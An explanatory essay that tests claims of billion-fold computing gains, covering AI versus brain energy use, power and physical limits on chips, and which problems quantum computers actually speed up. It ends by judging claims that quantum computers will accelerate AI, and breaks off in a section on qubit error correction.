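On the software tasks, the open model GLM 5.2 used 0.355 megajoules (MJ, millions of joules) per attempt and matched or beat the expert 80% of the time. The experts had needed 3.67 hours on average for the tasks it matched. Whether the machine wins depends on how much of the person you count:

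| What counts | Energy per software task |
|---|---|
| GLM 5.2, one attempt | 0.36 MJ |
| GLM 5.2, per successful result | 0.44 MJ |
| The expert's brain, 20 watts | 0.26 MJ |
| Brain and a 30-watt laptop | 0.66 MJ |
| The expert's whole body, about 100 watts | 1.3 MJ |

There were only five software tasks, so 80% means four of them. The judge also agreed with human reviewers on just 23 of 32 results, and the energy measurements excluded cooling. The average over all 220 tasks, weighted by each occupation's place in the economy, is more reliable and less favorable to the machine. GLM 5.2 used 0.43 MJ per task and saved 1.64 hours of expert time. In that time, a brain uses 0.12 MJ and a whole body 0.59 MJ. A smaller model, Gemma 4 31B, used 0.097 MJ and saved about an hour, which is close to what a brain uses in that time, but it matched the experts less often on valuable work.

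Mathematics problems show how much the equipment matters. Contestants in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) get three hours for 15 problems, or 12 minutes each, during which a brain uses 14 kilojoules. According to *Measuring the Inference Energy Efficiency of Open-Weight LLMs* (2026), models that scored above 80% needed 1.5 to 50 watt-hours (5 to 180 kilojoules) of chip energy per correct answer. *Where Does the Energy Go?* (2026) reports 313 kilojoules per problem for a complete system with step-by-step reasoning switched on. Depending on which figure is used, the machine needs just over a third of the brain's energy or more than twenty times as much.

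Batching probably explains part of that spread. Olin-Ammentorp calculates that a person speaking 200 words a minute uses 6 joules of brain energy per word. Language models on recent chips use less, but only with batching, whereas a brain is efficient without it. Long reasoning also increases energy use. In *Where Do the Joules Go?* (2026), answers to reasoning problems averaged 4,625 joules, 25 times as much as plain chat replies.

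Computing faster also takes more energy. When Zeinali and colleagues moved one model from a single H100 to eight, the tasks finished 22% sooner but used 3.24 times as much energy.

None of these figures includes the energy used for learning. Olin-Ammentorp estimates that 25 years of human life takes about as much energy as training a model with 10 billion weights, which is small by current standards. Ostrovsky (2026), in *What you need to know about AI energy use*, compares the energy used in Grok 4's final training run to a year's electricity for a town of 4,000 Americans. A company uses that energy only once for all copies of the model, though, while each person has to grow up separately.

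### The power bill

Working out the bill for a billion brain-equivalents takes three steps:

1. A billion brains at 10^15 FLOP/s make 10^24 FLOP/s.
2. At a round 10^12 operations per joule, typical of recent chips at 16 bits, that takes 10^12 watts, or 1,000 gigawatts.
3. The world used 28,600 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, according to the International Energy Agency (IEA's *Global electricity demand growth accelerates as markets navigate energy price shocks*). Dividing by the 8,760 hours in a year gives an average of 3,300 gigawatts. With growth of 3.6% in 2026 it is now about 3,400, so the machines would take nearly a third.

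The Rubin site's efficiency lowers the power needed to 625 gigawatts at 16 bits, or 18% of the world's electricity. At 4 bits, it is 71 gigawatts, about 2%. Uncertainty about how much computation the brain does affects the result more than the choice of chip. At 16 bits, the low estimate of 10^13 FLOP/s gives 6 gigawatts, while the high estimate of 10^17 gives 18 times the world's electricity.

For comparison, all the world's data centres, many of which do no AI work, used 485 terawatt-hours in 2025, an average of 55 gigawatts (IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*). Epoch AI estimates that running every AI chip sold by the end of 2025 at full load would take about 30 gigawatts. It multiplies the chips' total rated power, 12 gigawatts, by 2.5 to cover servers, networking and cooling. Some reports give a total nearer 10 gigawatts because they count only the chips.

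The largest site in November 2026, built for Anthropic and Amazon in New Carlisle, Indiana, has about 1,037 megawatts for its computing equipment, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). The largest under construction, Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, should reach 2,263 megawatts in 2028. A billion brain-equivalents on Rubin chips would fill roughly 600 sites the size of New Carlisle.

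Power also affects the dates. If sales of AI chips keep growing at their recent pace, the world's stock will reach a billion brain-equivalents in about 2030. Chips have been getting about 40% more efficient each year (Epoch AI's *AI energy use*), so by then the stock would need about 160 gigawatts at 16 bits, and more in practice because older chips would still be running. The IEA expects all data centres together to average 108 gigawatts in 2030. Ostrovsky is more optimistic and writes that AI data centres in the United States alone could demand 100 gigawatts by the end of the decade if the trend continues. The 2030 date therefore requires faster construction than the IEA's central projection. If spending levels off, the date moves to 2033 and the power needed falls to about 60 gigawatts, which looks feasible.

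Kurzweil's projected 10^35 calculations a second would take 10^23 watts at 10^12 operations per joule, nearly 600,000 times the power of the sunlight that reaches Earth. Rubin chips would reduce that to 360,000 times. All this power ends up as heat, and the Earth's surface would have to be at about 7,400 °C, hotter than the surface of the Sun, to radiate 10^23 watts into space.

The IEA reports that the energy used per AI task has fallen at least tenfold annually, but most of that fall comes from better algorithms, which don't reduce the power needed for a given number of FLOP/s. If a projection applies an efficiency gain far above 40% a year to hardware, it is probably counting algorithmic gains as hardware gains.

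### How much better ordinary chips can get

In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer, at IBM, found a minimum energy cost for erasing information. Before a computer resets a bit, the bit can be 0 or 1. Afterwards it can only be 0. Two possible physical states have become one, which lowers the bit's entropy, a measure of disorder, by k ln 2. Total entropy can't fall, so the surroundings must gain at least that much, and they gain it as heat:

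E = kT ln 2

Here k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10^−23 joules per kelvin, and T is the temperature in kelvins. At 300 K, a warm room, kT is 4.1 × 10^−21 joules. Multiplying by ln 2 (0.693) gives a Landauer limit of 2.9 × 10^−21 joules per bit erased. People often leave out the ln 2 and quote 4 × 10^−21. One joule is enough to erase at most 3.5 × 10^20 bits.

An H100 spends 7 × 10^−13 joules on a 16-bit operation, about 240 million times the limit for erasing one bit. Chips can't become that many times more efficient, because an operation erases many bits, and a circuit working right at the limit would constantly make errors.

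Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, estimated how much room is really left for CMOS, the type of circuit in nearly all of today's chips. They added the energy for switching transistors to the energy for charging the wires between them:

E = Q × N + C × L × N × V²

Q is the energy to switch one transistor. Reliable switching takes 10 to 100 times the Landauer limit or more, so they allowed a range of 3 × 10^−20 to 10^−18 joules. N is the number of transistors switched per operation. A bare 4-bit multiplier has about 300 transistors, of which perhaps a tenth switch at a time, so N ranges from 30 up to 3,000 to allow for control circuits. C is the wire's capacitance per metre, and L is the length of wire per transistor. V is the voltage, which they allowed to fall from today's 0.7 volts to between 0.6 and 0.1 volts.

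With the middle value of each range, switching uses about 5 × 10^−17 joules per operation and the wires use about the same, which gives roughly 10^16 operations per joule. Ho and colleagues drew many random combinations from the ranges and got a typical ceiling of 4.7 × 10^15 operations per joule for 4-bit operations. A 16-bit multiplication takes about 16 times as much circuitry, so the ceiling at 16 bits is 2.9 × 10^14, about 200 times the H100's efficiency. The estimate could easily be off by a factor of five either way.

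If energy efficiency improves by 40% a year, a 200-fold gain takes 16 years. Counting from 2022, when the H100 came out, ordinary chips would reach the ceiling around 2038, or between 2033 and 2043 if we allow for the factor of five in either direction. Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) documents the trend but can't show that it will last that long.

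At the recent pace of chip sales, the world's AI computing would grow a billion-fold from its end-2025 level by about 2049, which takes thirty doublings. Reaching the efficiency ceiling, a 200-fold gain, would supply fewer than eight of them. Whatever the budget, power use would still have to grow about five million times, from 30 gigawatts to 1.4 × 10^17 watts, which is most of the sunlight reaching the Earth.

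The ceiling separates the versions of the claim sharply:

| Claim | Operations per second | Power with Rubin chips, 16 bits | Power at the CMOS ceiling, 16 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A billion times one person | 10^24 | 18% of the world's electricity | 0.1% of the world's electricity |
| A billion times all eight billion people | 8 × 10^33 | 29,000 times Earth's sunlight | 160 times Earth's sunlight |
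| Kurzweil's total for 2045 | 10^35 | 360,000 times Earth's sunlight | 2,000 times Earth's sunlight |

Counting 4-bit operations would divide the last column by 16, which still leaves the second claim needing ten times Earth's sunlight.

### Ways round the ceiling

Ho and colleagues' ceiling applies only to ordinary digital (CMOS) chips, which lose the energy of each switch as heat. Engineers have proposed several alternatives, but the five companies in Epoch AI's sales data, which make nearly all the world's AI chips, still sell CMOS chips.

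Reversible chips are designed to recover energy that would otherwise be lost as heat. If a circuit never erases information, the Landauer limit doesn't apply to it, and if it charges and discharges its wires slowly enough, it can recover most of the energy. The heat per step is roughly inversely proportional to the time the step takes, so halving the heat means roughly halving the speed. Reversible chips could therefore raise throughput per watt while making each sequence of steps slower. In 2025 the start-up Vaire Computing produced a prototype that recovers part of the energy in a simple arithmetic circuit, which is far less complex than a processor that runs language models.

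Superconducting circuits carry current without resistance and use very little energy to switch, but they work only near absolute zero. Cooling them doesn't reduce the total energy required by the Landauer limit. The minimum heat released by erasing a bit is 75 times lower at 4 K than at 300 K, but even a perfect refrigerator needs 74 joules of work to move one joule of heat from 4 K to a room at 300 K, so the total is the same as for erasing the bit at 300 K. The main advantage of these circuits is that they may run much closer to the limit than transistors do. In 2020, a group at Yokohama National University demonstrated a 4-bit processor with about 20,000 switching elements, compared with 80 billion transistors in the H100.

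Light can carry data with little loss, and beams that pass through each other can multiply numbers, but converting signals between light and electricity takes energy. Lightmatter's optical processor, which the company described in 2025, ran standard neural networks at about 65 trillion operations a second on some 80 watts. That is 8 × 10^11 operations per joule, a little over half the H100's figure. The case for optics is stronger in communication, because sending one bit off a chip takes 1 to 10 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), while a 16-bit operation takes only about 0.15 picojoules by Ho and colleagues' figures.

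Neuromorphic (brain-like) chips put memory next to the circuits that do arithmetic, and compute only when a signal arrives. Intel's Hala Point, from 2024, simulates 1.15 billion neurons and 128 billion synapses using up to 2,600 watts. A brain has at least 780 times as many synapses and uses less than a hundredth of the power. Olin-Ammentorp thinks such designs should focus on cheap, dense memory and on learning during use, because the big chip makers are already making multiplication more efficient. He estimates the brain's storage capacity at 59 to 590 terabytes, at least 200 times the 288 gigabytes of the largest chip in his survey.

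Any of these could eventually raise the ceiling. But anyone who relies on one in a forecast for the 2040s should name it and explain how it would get from a laboratory demonstration to billions of chips in about twenty years.

### The ultimate limits

Some writers instead cite the limits set by fundamental physics. In the 1960s Hans Bremermann divided the energy in a kilogram of matter, mc², by Planck's constant, h, and concluded that a one-kilogram computer could process at most about 1.4 × 10^50 bits a second. The physicist Seth Lloyd made a more careful calculation in *Ultimate physical limits to computation* (2000). Under quantum mechanics, a system with energy E can change from one distinguishable state to another at most 4E/h times a second. For one kilogram, that gives 5.4 × 10^50 operations a second.

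By Lloyd's figure, Kurzweil's 10^35 would need less matter than a typical bacterium contains. But a computer at the limit would have to use all its mass as energy for computing, 9 × 10^16 joules per kilogram, which is about as much as a 20-megaton bomb releases. Nobody knows how to build one. Lloyd's and Bremermann's limits permit every version of the billion-fold claim, so "physics allows it", when based on either limit, is a weak argument for any particular version.

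### A thought in 0.2 nanoseconds

The power bill limits throughput. The speed of light limits serial speed, and it does so however much electricity is available.

A person takes about 0.2 seconds to respond to something they see. A machine a billion times faster would respond in 0.2 nanoseconds. In that time, a chip running at 5 GHz completes one clock cycle and light travels 6 centimetres.

| Speed-up | Time for a 0.2-second response | Distance light travels | Cycles of a 5 GHz chip |
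|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 20 microseconds | 6 km | 100,000 |
| 1 million | 0.2 microseconds | 60 m | 1,000 |
| 100 million | 2 nanoseconds | 60 cm | 10 |
| 1 billion | 0.2 nanoseconds | 6 cm | 1 |

A chip can do a simple step, such as an addition, in one clock cycle. A brain does about a hundred sequential steps a second, or about 20 in a 0.2-second response. If a chip needs 88 cycles to do the work of each brain step, as in Max H's calculation for a simple neuron, the same response takes 1,760 cycles. At 5 GHz that is 352 nanoseconds, about 570,000 times faster than the person. A billion-fold speed-up would need a clock of 8,800 GHz, about a thousand times the record for a processor. This limit doesn't apply to arithmetic, because a multiplication takes a chip only a few cycles and a person minutes.

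The machine would also have to be small, which makes the problem worse. For a signal to travel from the centre to the edge and back within 0.2 nanoseconds, the edge can be no more than 3 centimetres away, so the whole machine would have to fit into a ball slightly smaller than a tennis ball.

That ball would also have to do a billion times a brain's work each second, or 10^24 FLOP/s on the middle estimate. At the CMOS efficiency ceiling for 16-bit operations, it would give off 3.4 gigawatts of heat, as much power as three large nuclear reactors generate. That is 30 million watts per cubic centimetre, about 30,000 times the power density of a high-end processor. Using 4-bit operations would reduce that ratio to 1,900. Spreading the work over a larger machine would make the heat manageable, but the signals would arrive too late.

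## Finding which problems a quantum computer speeds up

Heat and signal delays limit how fast a machine can take each step, but quantum computers can solve some problems in fewer steps. The quantum speed-up is the number of steps the best classical algorithm (one for an ordinary computer) needs to solve a problem, divided by the number a quantum algorithm needs. It ranges from none to far more than a billion depending on the problem, so a figure for how much faster quantum computers are means little unless you know the task.

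### Why a quantum computer doesn't try every answer

Thirty qubits can be in a combination of all the strings of 30 zeros and ones, about a billion of them. According to the usual explanation of quantum speedups, if each string stands for a possible answer, the computer tests a billion answers at once.

The qubits can be in such a combination, but measuring them gives only one string, and the rest of the combination is lost. If the machine had only checked every answer side by side, that string would be random, with a one in a billion chance of being right, which is no better than guessing. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist who studies the limits of quantum computing, warns at the top of his blog that quantum computers won't solve hard problems instantly "by just trying all solutions in parallel" (see the header above *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, 2026).

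The speed-up comes from interference. Each string has an amplitude, a number whose square gives the chance of measuring that string. Unlike probabilities, amplitudes can be negative, so two routes to the same string can cancel. A quantum algorithm is a sequence of operations arranged so that the wrong answers mostly cancel and the right ones build up.

Two closed boxes are enough to show this. (Swayne (2026), in *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups*, pictures the input to a computation as a row of such boxes.) Each box holds a 0 or a 1, and the question is whether they hold the same bit. An ordinary computer has to open both. A quantum computer needs one query, or look at the input:

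1. A qubit starts in an equal combination of "box A" and "box B". Each has an amplitude of 0.71, because 0.71 squared is a half.
2. The query flips the sign of the amplitude for any box that holds a 1.
3. The next operation replaces the two amplitudes with their sum and their difference, each divided by √2.
4. If the boxes match, the two amplitudes had the same sign, so the difference is zero. If they don't match, the sum is zero. Measuring the qubit therefore shows for certain whether they match.

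The computer needs one fewer query because it determines only whether the boxes match, not what is in either of them.

### Why 2^n amplitudes don't mean 2^n times the power

Adding a qubit doesn't double a quantum computer's power, though people often conclude that it does because describing n qubits takes 2^n amplitudes. IBM already rents out time on Nighthawk r2, a 120-qubit chip (Starr, 2026, *IBM's Quantum Computer Completes in 19 Seconds What Could Take a Supercomputer*). If every extra qubit did double the power, one such chip would do 2^120, or about 1.3 × 10^36, calculations at once, which is more than Kurzweil expected from all the computers produced in 2045.

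Nobody can read out the amplitudes. Measuring 30 qubits gives only 30 bits, less than it takes to store four letters. A program also can't change a single amplitude the way it changes a number in memory. Each basic operation acts on one or two qubits and changes all the amplitudes in the same pattern, so the parallel work it can do is very restricted.

Ordinary probability can involve just as many numbers. A full description of thirty tossed coins lists a probability for each of about a billion possible results, but nobody thinks the coins are doing a billion calculations. Unlike probabilities, the amplitudes that describe qubits can cancel. This helps only when someone has found a way to make the wrong answers cancel, and nobody has found one for most problems.

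2^n is the number of amplitudes an ordinary computer must store to simulate n qubits by brute force. At 16 bytes per amplitude, 30 qubits take 17 gigabytes, which fits on a good laptop, and 50 qubits take 18 million gigabytes.

### Factoring and molecules

The physicist Richard Feynman suggested in 1982 using quantum effects to simulate quantum systems, according to the National Academies' *Quantum Computing* (2019). Interest grew after 1994, when Peter Shor showed that a quantum computer could quickly factor large numbers (split them into the primes that multiply to give them). Much of internet encryption relies on factoring being hard.

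Shor's method turns factoring into a search for a repeating pattern. To factor 15, pick a smaller number, say 7, and divide its powers by 15. The remainders are 7, 4, 13, 1, and then the same four again, so the pattern has a period of 4. Halfway through the cycle the remainder is 4, and the numbers on either side of it, 3 and 5, are the factors of 15. (With larger numbers the last step takes a little more arithmetic, and some choices fail, so you pick again.)

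For a number hundreds of digits long, the period is far too long to find by listing remainders. The quantum computer prepares a combination of a huge number of powers and computes all their remainders together. It then applies an operation that makes the amplitudes cancel except at values that reveal the period. Measuring the result gives one of those values, and a few runs are usually enough to find the period.

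Spiropulu and Neven (2026), in *Quantum + AI = Quantum AI*, estimate that a classical supercomputer would need trillions of years to factor a 2,048-bit number, while a quantum computer would need hours. A trillion years is nearly 9 × 10^15 hours, so even a quantum computer that took a hundred hours would be almost 90,000 billion times faster. A quantum speed-up of more than a billion is therefore realistic for this task, although nobody has yet built a quantum computer large and reliable enough to do it.

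People usually describe Shor's speed-up as exponential over known classical methods. Nobody has proved that a fast classical method is impossible, but Spiropulu and Neven point to about fifty years of failure to find one, which is good evidence.

Simulating molecules and materials is closer to what Feynman had in mind. Electrons in a molecule follow quantum rules, so the computation needed to simulate them by brute force on a classical computer doubles with each added part, as it does for qubits. A quantum computer can represent the electrons with qubits and let the qubits evolve by the same rules. The size of the speed-up depends on the molecule, because chemists already have good classical approximations for many of them. Spiropulu and Neven concede that such approximations exist for some properties of molecules in their lowest-energy state, and see a stronger case for quantum computers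 in simulating systems that change over time. One of their examples, how a fast particle slows down in the hot, dense fuel of a fusion reactor, is also extremely hard to measure.

They are more optimistic than most about other uses. They count at least seventy quantum algorithms with some advantage and expect many more, including some for optimisation, which means finding the best of many possible arrangements. Neven founded and leads Google's quantum laboratory, so he has an interest in the list being long. Most of the speedups they describe for optimisation are quadratic, like those of the next algorithm.

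### Searching a billion items in 25,000 steps

Suppose one item in a list of N is the right one, and the only way to find it is to check items. A classical search takes up to N checks, or half that on average. In 1996 Lov Grover found a quantum algorithm that takes about

(π/4) × √N

steps. For a billion items, √N is 31,623 and the result is 24,836, or about 25,000. That is 40,000 times fewer than the worst case for a classical search and 20,000 times fewer than the average.

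With four items, every amplitude starts at 0.5. The check flips the sign of the right item's amplitude, which gives 0.5, 0.5, −0.5 and 0.5, with an average of 0.25. The algorithm then reflects every amplitude about that average. The three wrong items' amplitudes move from 0.25 above the average to 0.25 below it, which is 0, and the right item's amplitude moves from 0.75 below to 0.75 above, which is 1. After this single step, a measurement is certain to give the right item.

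In a longer list, each step moves only a little amplitude to the right item:

| Steps, for a billion items | Chance of measuring the right one |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in a billion |
| 1 | 9 in a billion |
| 1,000 | 0.4% |
| 10,000 | 35% |
| 24,836 | almost 100% |
| 50,000 | 0.04% |

The chance of finding the right item drops in the last row because, after the peak, the same operations start moving amplitude back to the wrong items. The search also takes more than one step, which it wouldn't if the machine tried all the answers at once.

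Charles Bennett, Ethan Bernstein, Gilles Brassard and Umesh Vazirani proved that no quantum algorithm can do substantially better than Grover's at searching an unordered list. The speed-up for this problem will therefore remain quadratic even if the hardware improves.

By the formula, the speedup can still reach a billion if the list has about 6 × 10^17 items, which a quantum computer would search in about 600 million steps. But this speedup counts steps, and the gain in time is smaller because each quantum step is much slower than a classical one, largely because of error correction. The quantum steps must also run one after another, so adding computers helps less. If a thousand ordinary computers each search a thousandth of the list, they finish 1,000 times sooner than one would. A thousand quantum computers splitting the list the same way finish only about 32 times sooner, because the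 number of steps each one needs shrinks with the square root of its share.

Grover's algorithm is also mainly useful for searching lists that a program can generate, such as all the possible keys to a code. If the billion items are records in an ordinary database, just loading them takes a billion steps.

### A proof that exponential savings need structure

Shor's algorithm works because the remainders repeat. A problem that Dan Simon devised in 1994 shows how much faster a quantum computer can be when there is a pattern to find. You are given a function that turns each 60-bit string into another, and you are promised that flipping one particular set of bits in the input never changes the output. You have to find that set. The obvious classical method is to query inputs until two give the same output, which takes on the order of a billion (2^30) queries, while a quantum computer needs about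 60.

Almost no functions satisfy such a promise. In 2009 Aaronson and Andris Ambainis posed a conjecture implying that a quantum computer would not save that much on data with no pattern, at least for yes-or-no questions. Turturean (2026) proved it in November in *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture*, using a research system built on an unreleased Anthropic model. The proof assistant Lean has checked every step.

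Take a quantum algorithm that answers a yes-or-no question about a long row of boxes with T queries. The theorem implies that a classical algorithm can estimate its chance of answering yes, on almost every way of filling the boxes, with a number of queries that is at most a fixed power of T. The classical algorithm works as follows:

1. The chance of "yes" is a polynomial in the bits in the boxes, an expression made by adding and multiplying them, and its degree is at most 2T.
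2. Unless the polynomial is nearly constant, at least one bit has a sizeable influence on it, so that flipping the bit tends to change the result. This is what Turturean proved. Earlier results allowed the influence to be exponentially small.
3. The algorithm opens that box and puts the bit into the polynomial, which leaves a polynomial in fewer bits.
4. It repeats this until what remains is almost constant. That constant is its estimate.

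The bound is (4T)^8 / (ε^14 × δ^8) queries, where T is the number of quantum queries, ε is the error allowed in the estimate and δ is the share of inputs on which the algorithm may fail. With 100 quantum queries and both ε and δ set to 0.1, the bound is 6.6 × 10^42. The theorem therefore leaves room for a billion-fold saving in queries on a particular task of this kind, but it rules out savings that keep growing exponentially as the problem gets larger.

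The theorem also counts only how often an algorithm reads the input. It doesn't limit how long the classical algorithm takes to work out which bit to read next, and that may be a very long time. Blanc, Docter and colleagues (2026) point out in *Proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis Conjecture* that the same claim is false for problems that ask for an item instead of a yes or no. Takashi Yamakawa and Mark Zhandry had already found such a problem, where a quantum algorithm needs exponentially fewer queries than a classical one on random data.

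Aaronson writes that the result rules out speed-ups most experts already didn't believe in, and doesn't change how anyone builds quantum computers. The result is more useful for checking popular accounts. For yes-or-no questions, a promise of exponential speed-ups whatever the data now contradicts a theorem as well as expert opinion.

### A classical algorithm overtakes Grover, in theory

A few weeks earlier, classical computers had improved on a problem that people often expect quantum computers to solve faster. In 3-SAT, you have a list of three-part conditions, such as "A is true, or B is false, or C is true", and must decide whether some setting of the variables meets them all. With n variables, there are 2^n settings. Many planning and scheduling problems can be rewritten in this form.

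Plain Grover search takes about 2^(n/2) steps, or 1.41^n. Good classical methods don't try every setting, though, and Aaronson, in *Xavier Waintal responds (tl;dr Grover is still quadratically faster)*, gives their running time as about 1.3^n. The fair contest is between the best classical method and a quantum version that uses the same shortcuts. If Grover's square root applied to all of the classical method's work, the quantum version would take about 1.14^n. For 100 variables:

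| Method | Steps |
|---|---|
| Trying every setting | 1.3 × 10^30 |
| Plain Grover search | 10^15 |
| Good classical method | 2.5 × 10^11 |
| Grover combined with the classical method | 500,000 |

Comparing Grover's algorithm with trying every setting makes the speed-up look far larger than it is. On 3-SAT, plain Grover is slower than a good program on an ordinary computer.

All four of these running times are exponential, meaning that the exponent is a fixed fraction of n. In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed that this was unavoidable for classical computers, in what became the Exponential Time Hypothesis. In October 2026 AI models at OpenAI and Anthropic refuted it. The provenance statement of Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) dates the core algorithm to 16 October, when an internal Claude model found it with no human input. The theorist Lance Fortnow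 gives the new running time in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). Apart from a smaller factor, it is 2 raised to a constant times

n × log log n / √(log n)

The fraction after n shrinks towards zero as n grows, so for large enough n the algorithm takes fewer steps than any method that needs 1.41^n, 1.14^n, or any other fixed number above 1 to the power n. That includes every Grover-style search of the settings.

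But the long run here means very large n. Suppose the constant is 1 and the logarithms are to base 2. When n is 2^256, log n is 256, its logarithm is 8 and its square root is 16, so the exponent is n/2, the same as plain Grover's. A problem that size has about 10^77 variables, not far short of the number of atoms in the observable universe.

The real constants are worse. *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (Majdoddin, 2026) improves Anthropic's method and estimates that it would overtake the best earlier classical algorithms on general 3-SAT only at 2^(8.6 billion) variables, a number with 2.6 billion digits. According to Majdoddin, both companies' papers state that the algorithms are not meant for use. Fortnow predicts in *Another Step Towards Optiland* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that this approach will never beat the method used in practical 3-SAT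 programs, which learn a new condition from every dead end.

The result is also narrower than it sounds. It gives nothing new for the travelling salesman problem (finding the shortest route through a set of cities), because rewriting that problem as 3-SAT adds too many variables. In *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026) call the new algorithms "slightly subexponential" and show that much of the old theory still holds under a weaker assumption.

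The new algorithms also count the solutions, and simulating a quantum computer can be turned into a counting problem of this sort. *Implications of Sub-Exponential Counting for Quantum Advantage* (2026) examines whether quantum computers have therefore become easier to imitate, and concludes that the situation has probably not changed much. For anyone checking a forecast, the main lesson is that a quantum speed-up is measured against the best classical method known today. The hypothesis had stood for 27 years, and the belief that factoring is hard for classical computers also rests on nobody having found a fast method.

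### Judging a record

Quantum computing companies regularly announce that a chip has done in minutes what would take a supercomputer thousands of years or more. Readers can judge such a claim by finding out what the task was, which classical method and machine the company compared the chip with, whether anyone can check the answer, and what other researchers have said since.

In 2019, Google announced that Sycamore, a chip with 53 working qubits, had taken 200 seconds to do a task that would take the best supercomputer 10,000 years. The claimed speedup was about 1.6 billion times.

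The task was random circuit sampling. The chip runs a random series of operations on its qubits and measures them, a million times, to produce strings of zeros and ones with the right frequencies. The strings themselves have almost no use. The task favours a quantum computer about as much as any task can, because a classical computer has to imitate what the chip does naturally.

The 10,000 years was an estimate for one classical method, and better ones followed:

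| Classical method | Time | Ratio to Sycamore's 200 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Google's estimate, 2019 | 10,000 years | Sycamore 1.6 billion times faster |
| IBM's estimate, 2019, storing the amplitudes on disk | 2.5 days | Sycamore 1,100 times faster |
| Feng Pan and colleagues, 2022, on 512 graphics chips | 15 hours | Sycamore 270 times faster |
| A Chinese team, 2024, on 1,432 Nvidia A100s | under half a minute for the same number of samples | classical machine about 7 times faster |

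IBM never ran its version, but the other two teams ran theirs. The ratio fell by ten orders of magnitude in five years, mostly because people found better ways to do the calculation. Sycamore's output was also noisy, and the classical programs only had to match that output.

Google's next chip, Willow, has 105 qubits. In December 2024 the company reported that Willow had finished a larger sampling task in under five minutes, and estimated that the supercomputer Frontier would need 10^25 years, a ratio of about 10^30. If classical methods gained another ten orders of magnitude, Willow would still be 10^20 times faster, so this lead looks much safer than Sycamore's. But the 10^25-year estimate depends heavily on the classical machine's memory capacity, and Google's estimates for a machine with unlimited memory were far lower. Google also acknowledged that the test has no known practical application.

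Nobody can check Willow's samples directly, because doing so takes a classical computer exponential time. Aaronson, in *Updates!*, calls this the central problem of all current sampling experiments. Researchers instead check smaller or simpler circuits and assume the full circuit behaves the same way.

Google's Quantum Echoes experiment, published in October 2025, was designed to produce a result that another quantum computer could check. The Willow chip runs a series of operations forwards, disturbs one qubit, runs the series backwards and measures how far the disturbance has spread. The result is a number called an out-of-time-order correlator. Random samples differ on every run, but a second quantum computer of similar quality should get the same number. Google said the calculation took Willow 2.1 hours and estimated that it would take the Frontier supercomputer 3.2 years, about 13,000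 times as long.

Spiropulu and Neven describe this as the first AI-relevant algorithm on which a quantum computer has beaten supercomputers, since such numbers can help work out the structure of molecules from magnetic measurements. Google's team and researchers at Berkeley tried that on small organic molecules, but these were simple enough for ordinary computers too. Aaronson was more guarded about the speed-up. He wrote that, "if true", it was a great step towards a checkable advantage on a useful task, "for some definition of 'useful'". As with Sycamore, Google had tested the classical methods it knew of, which doesn't rule out a better one.

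The latest record, from September 2026, went back to random sampling. Tigran Sedrakyan of the company BlueQubit and colleagues used 61 of the 120 qubits on IBM's Nighthawk r2, through the ordinary cloud service. They drew a million samples in 19 seconds and estimated that Frontier would need about 110 years, a ratio of 180 million. As Starr reports, they acknowledge that better classical algorithms could greatly reduce that figure. They also published the amount of arithmetic behind the estimate, 1.2 × 10^27 operations, so anyone can try a different machine:

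| Machine | Operations per second | Time | Nighthawk's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier, at the speed the team assumed | 3.5 × 10^17 | 110 years | 180 million |
| LineShine, at its speed on the TOP500 test | 2.2 × 10^18 | 17 years | 29 million |
| 40,000 Rubin chips, 16-bit peak | 1.6 × 10^20 | 3 months | 400,000 |

The last row is optimistic because it assumes peak speed and uses 16-bit numbers, which may not be precise enough. Even so, the choice of computer reduces the ratio by a factor of more than 100, before anyone improves the algorithm.

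It would be a worse mistake to treat the published figure as a measure of the chip's general computing power. The figure counts the operations a classical computer would need to imitate the chip, and the chip can't use them for anything else. A pocket calculator is better at multiplying two ten-digit numbers. Dividing 1.2 × 10^27 operations by 19 seconds gives 6 × 10^25 a second, or about 60 billion brain-equivalents, but this doesn't mean the chip is 60 billion times as powerful as a human brain.

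## Judging whether quantum computers could speed up AI

Gawdat begins his argument for quantum-powered AI with Google's Sycamore chip. In his interview with Thought Economics, he says that Sycamore took 200 seconds to solve "one of the most complex mathematical problems known to humanity", and that the fastest ordinary computer would have taken 10,000 years. He then cites a later version of AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go-playing program, that learned to beat the original in days or weeks. With a quantum computer, he says, such learning "might take a microsecond".

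The argument fails because it applies a ratio measured on one task to a different task. According to MIT Technology Review, Google chose Sycamore's task, random circuit sampling, just to show that the chip worked as a quantum computer should. Training AlphaGo means playing huge numbers of games and adjusting the program's weights, which is mostly multiplication. Similarly, a soap film stretched across a wire frame settles into the smallest possible surface faster than many computers could calculate it, but that speed wouldn't help train a Go program.

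The arithmetic is also wrong. Three weeks is 1.8 million seconds, and dividing that by Sycamore's claimed speedup of 1.6 billion gives about a millisecond, a thousand times longer than Gawdat's microsecond. A superconducting machine like Google's completes about one round of error correction in a microsecond, which is too little for even one reliable multiplication.

Articles that make this mistake usually quote the 10,000 years without naming the task. A quantum computer might still speed up AI, but that would require a quantum algorithm for work that AI actually does. The algorithm would also have to save enough steps to make up for the extra work of keeping qubits reliable, the slowness of each operation and the time taken to load the data.

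### Physical qubits per logical qubit

Operations on good qubits today fail roughly once in a thousand times, while useful algorithms need millions or billions of operations. Engineers therefore spread each logical qubit over a grid of physical ones. The machine repeatedly compares neighbouring qubits without measuring the data they hold, and an ordinary computer uses the mismatches to identify which errors have occurred. In the best-studied scheme, the surface code, a grid d qubits wide needs about 2d² physical qubits, including those that do the checking.

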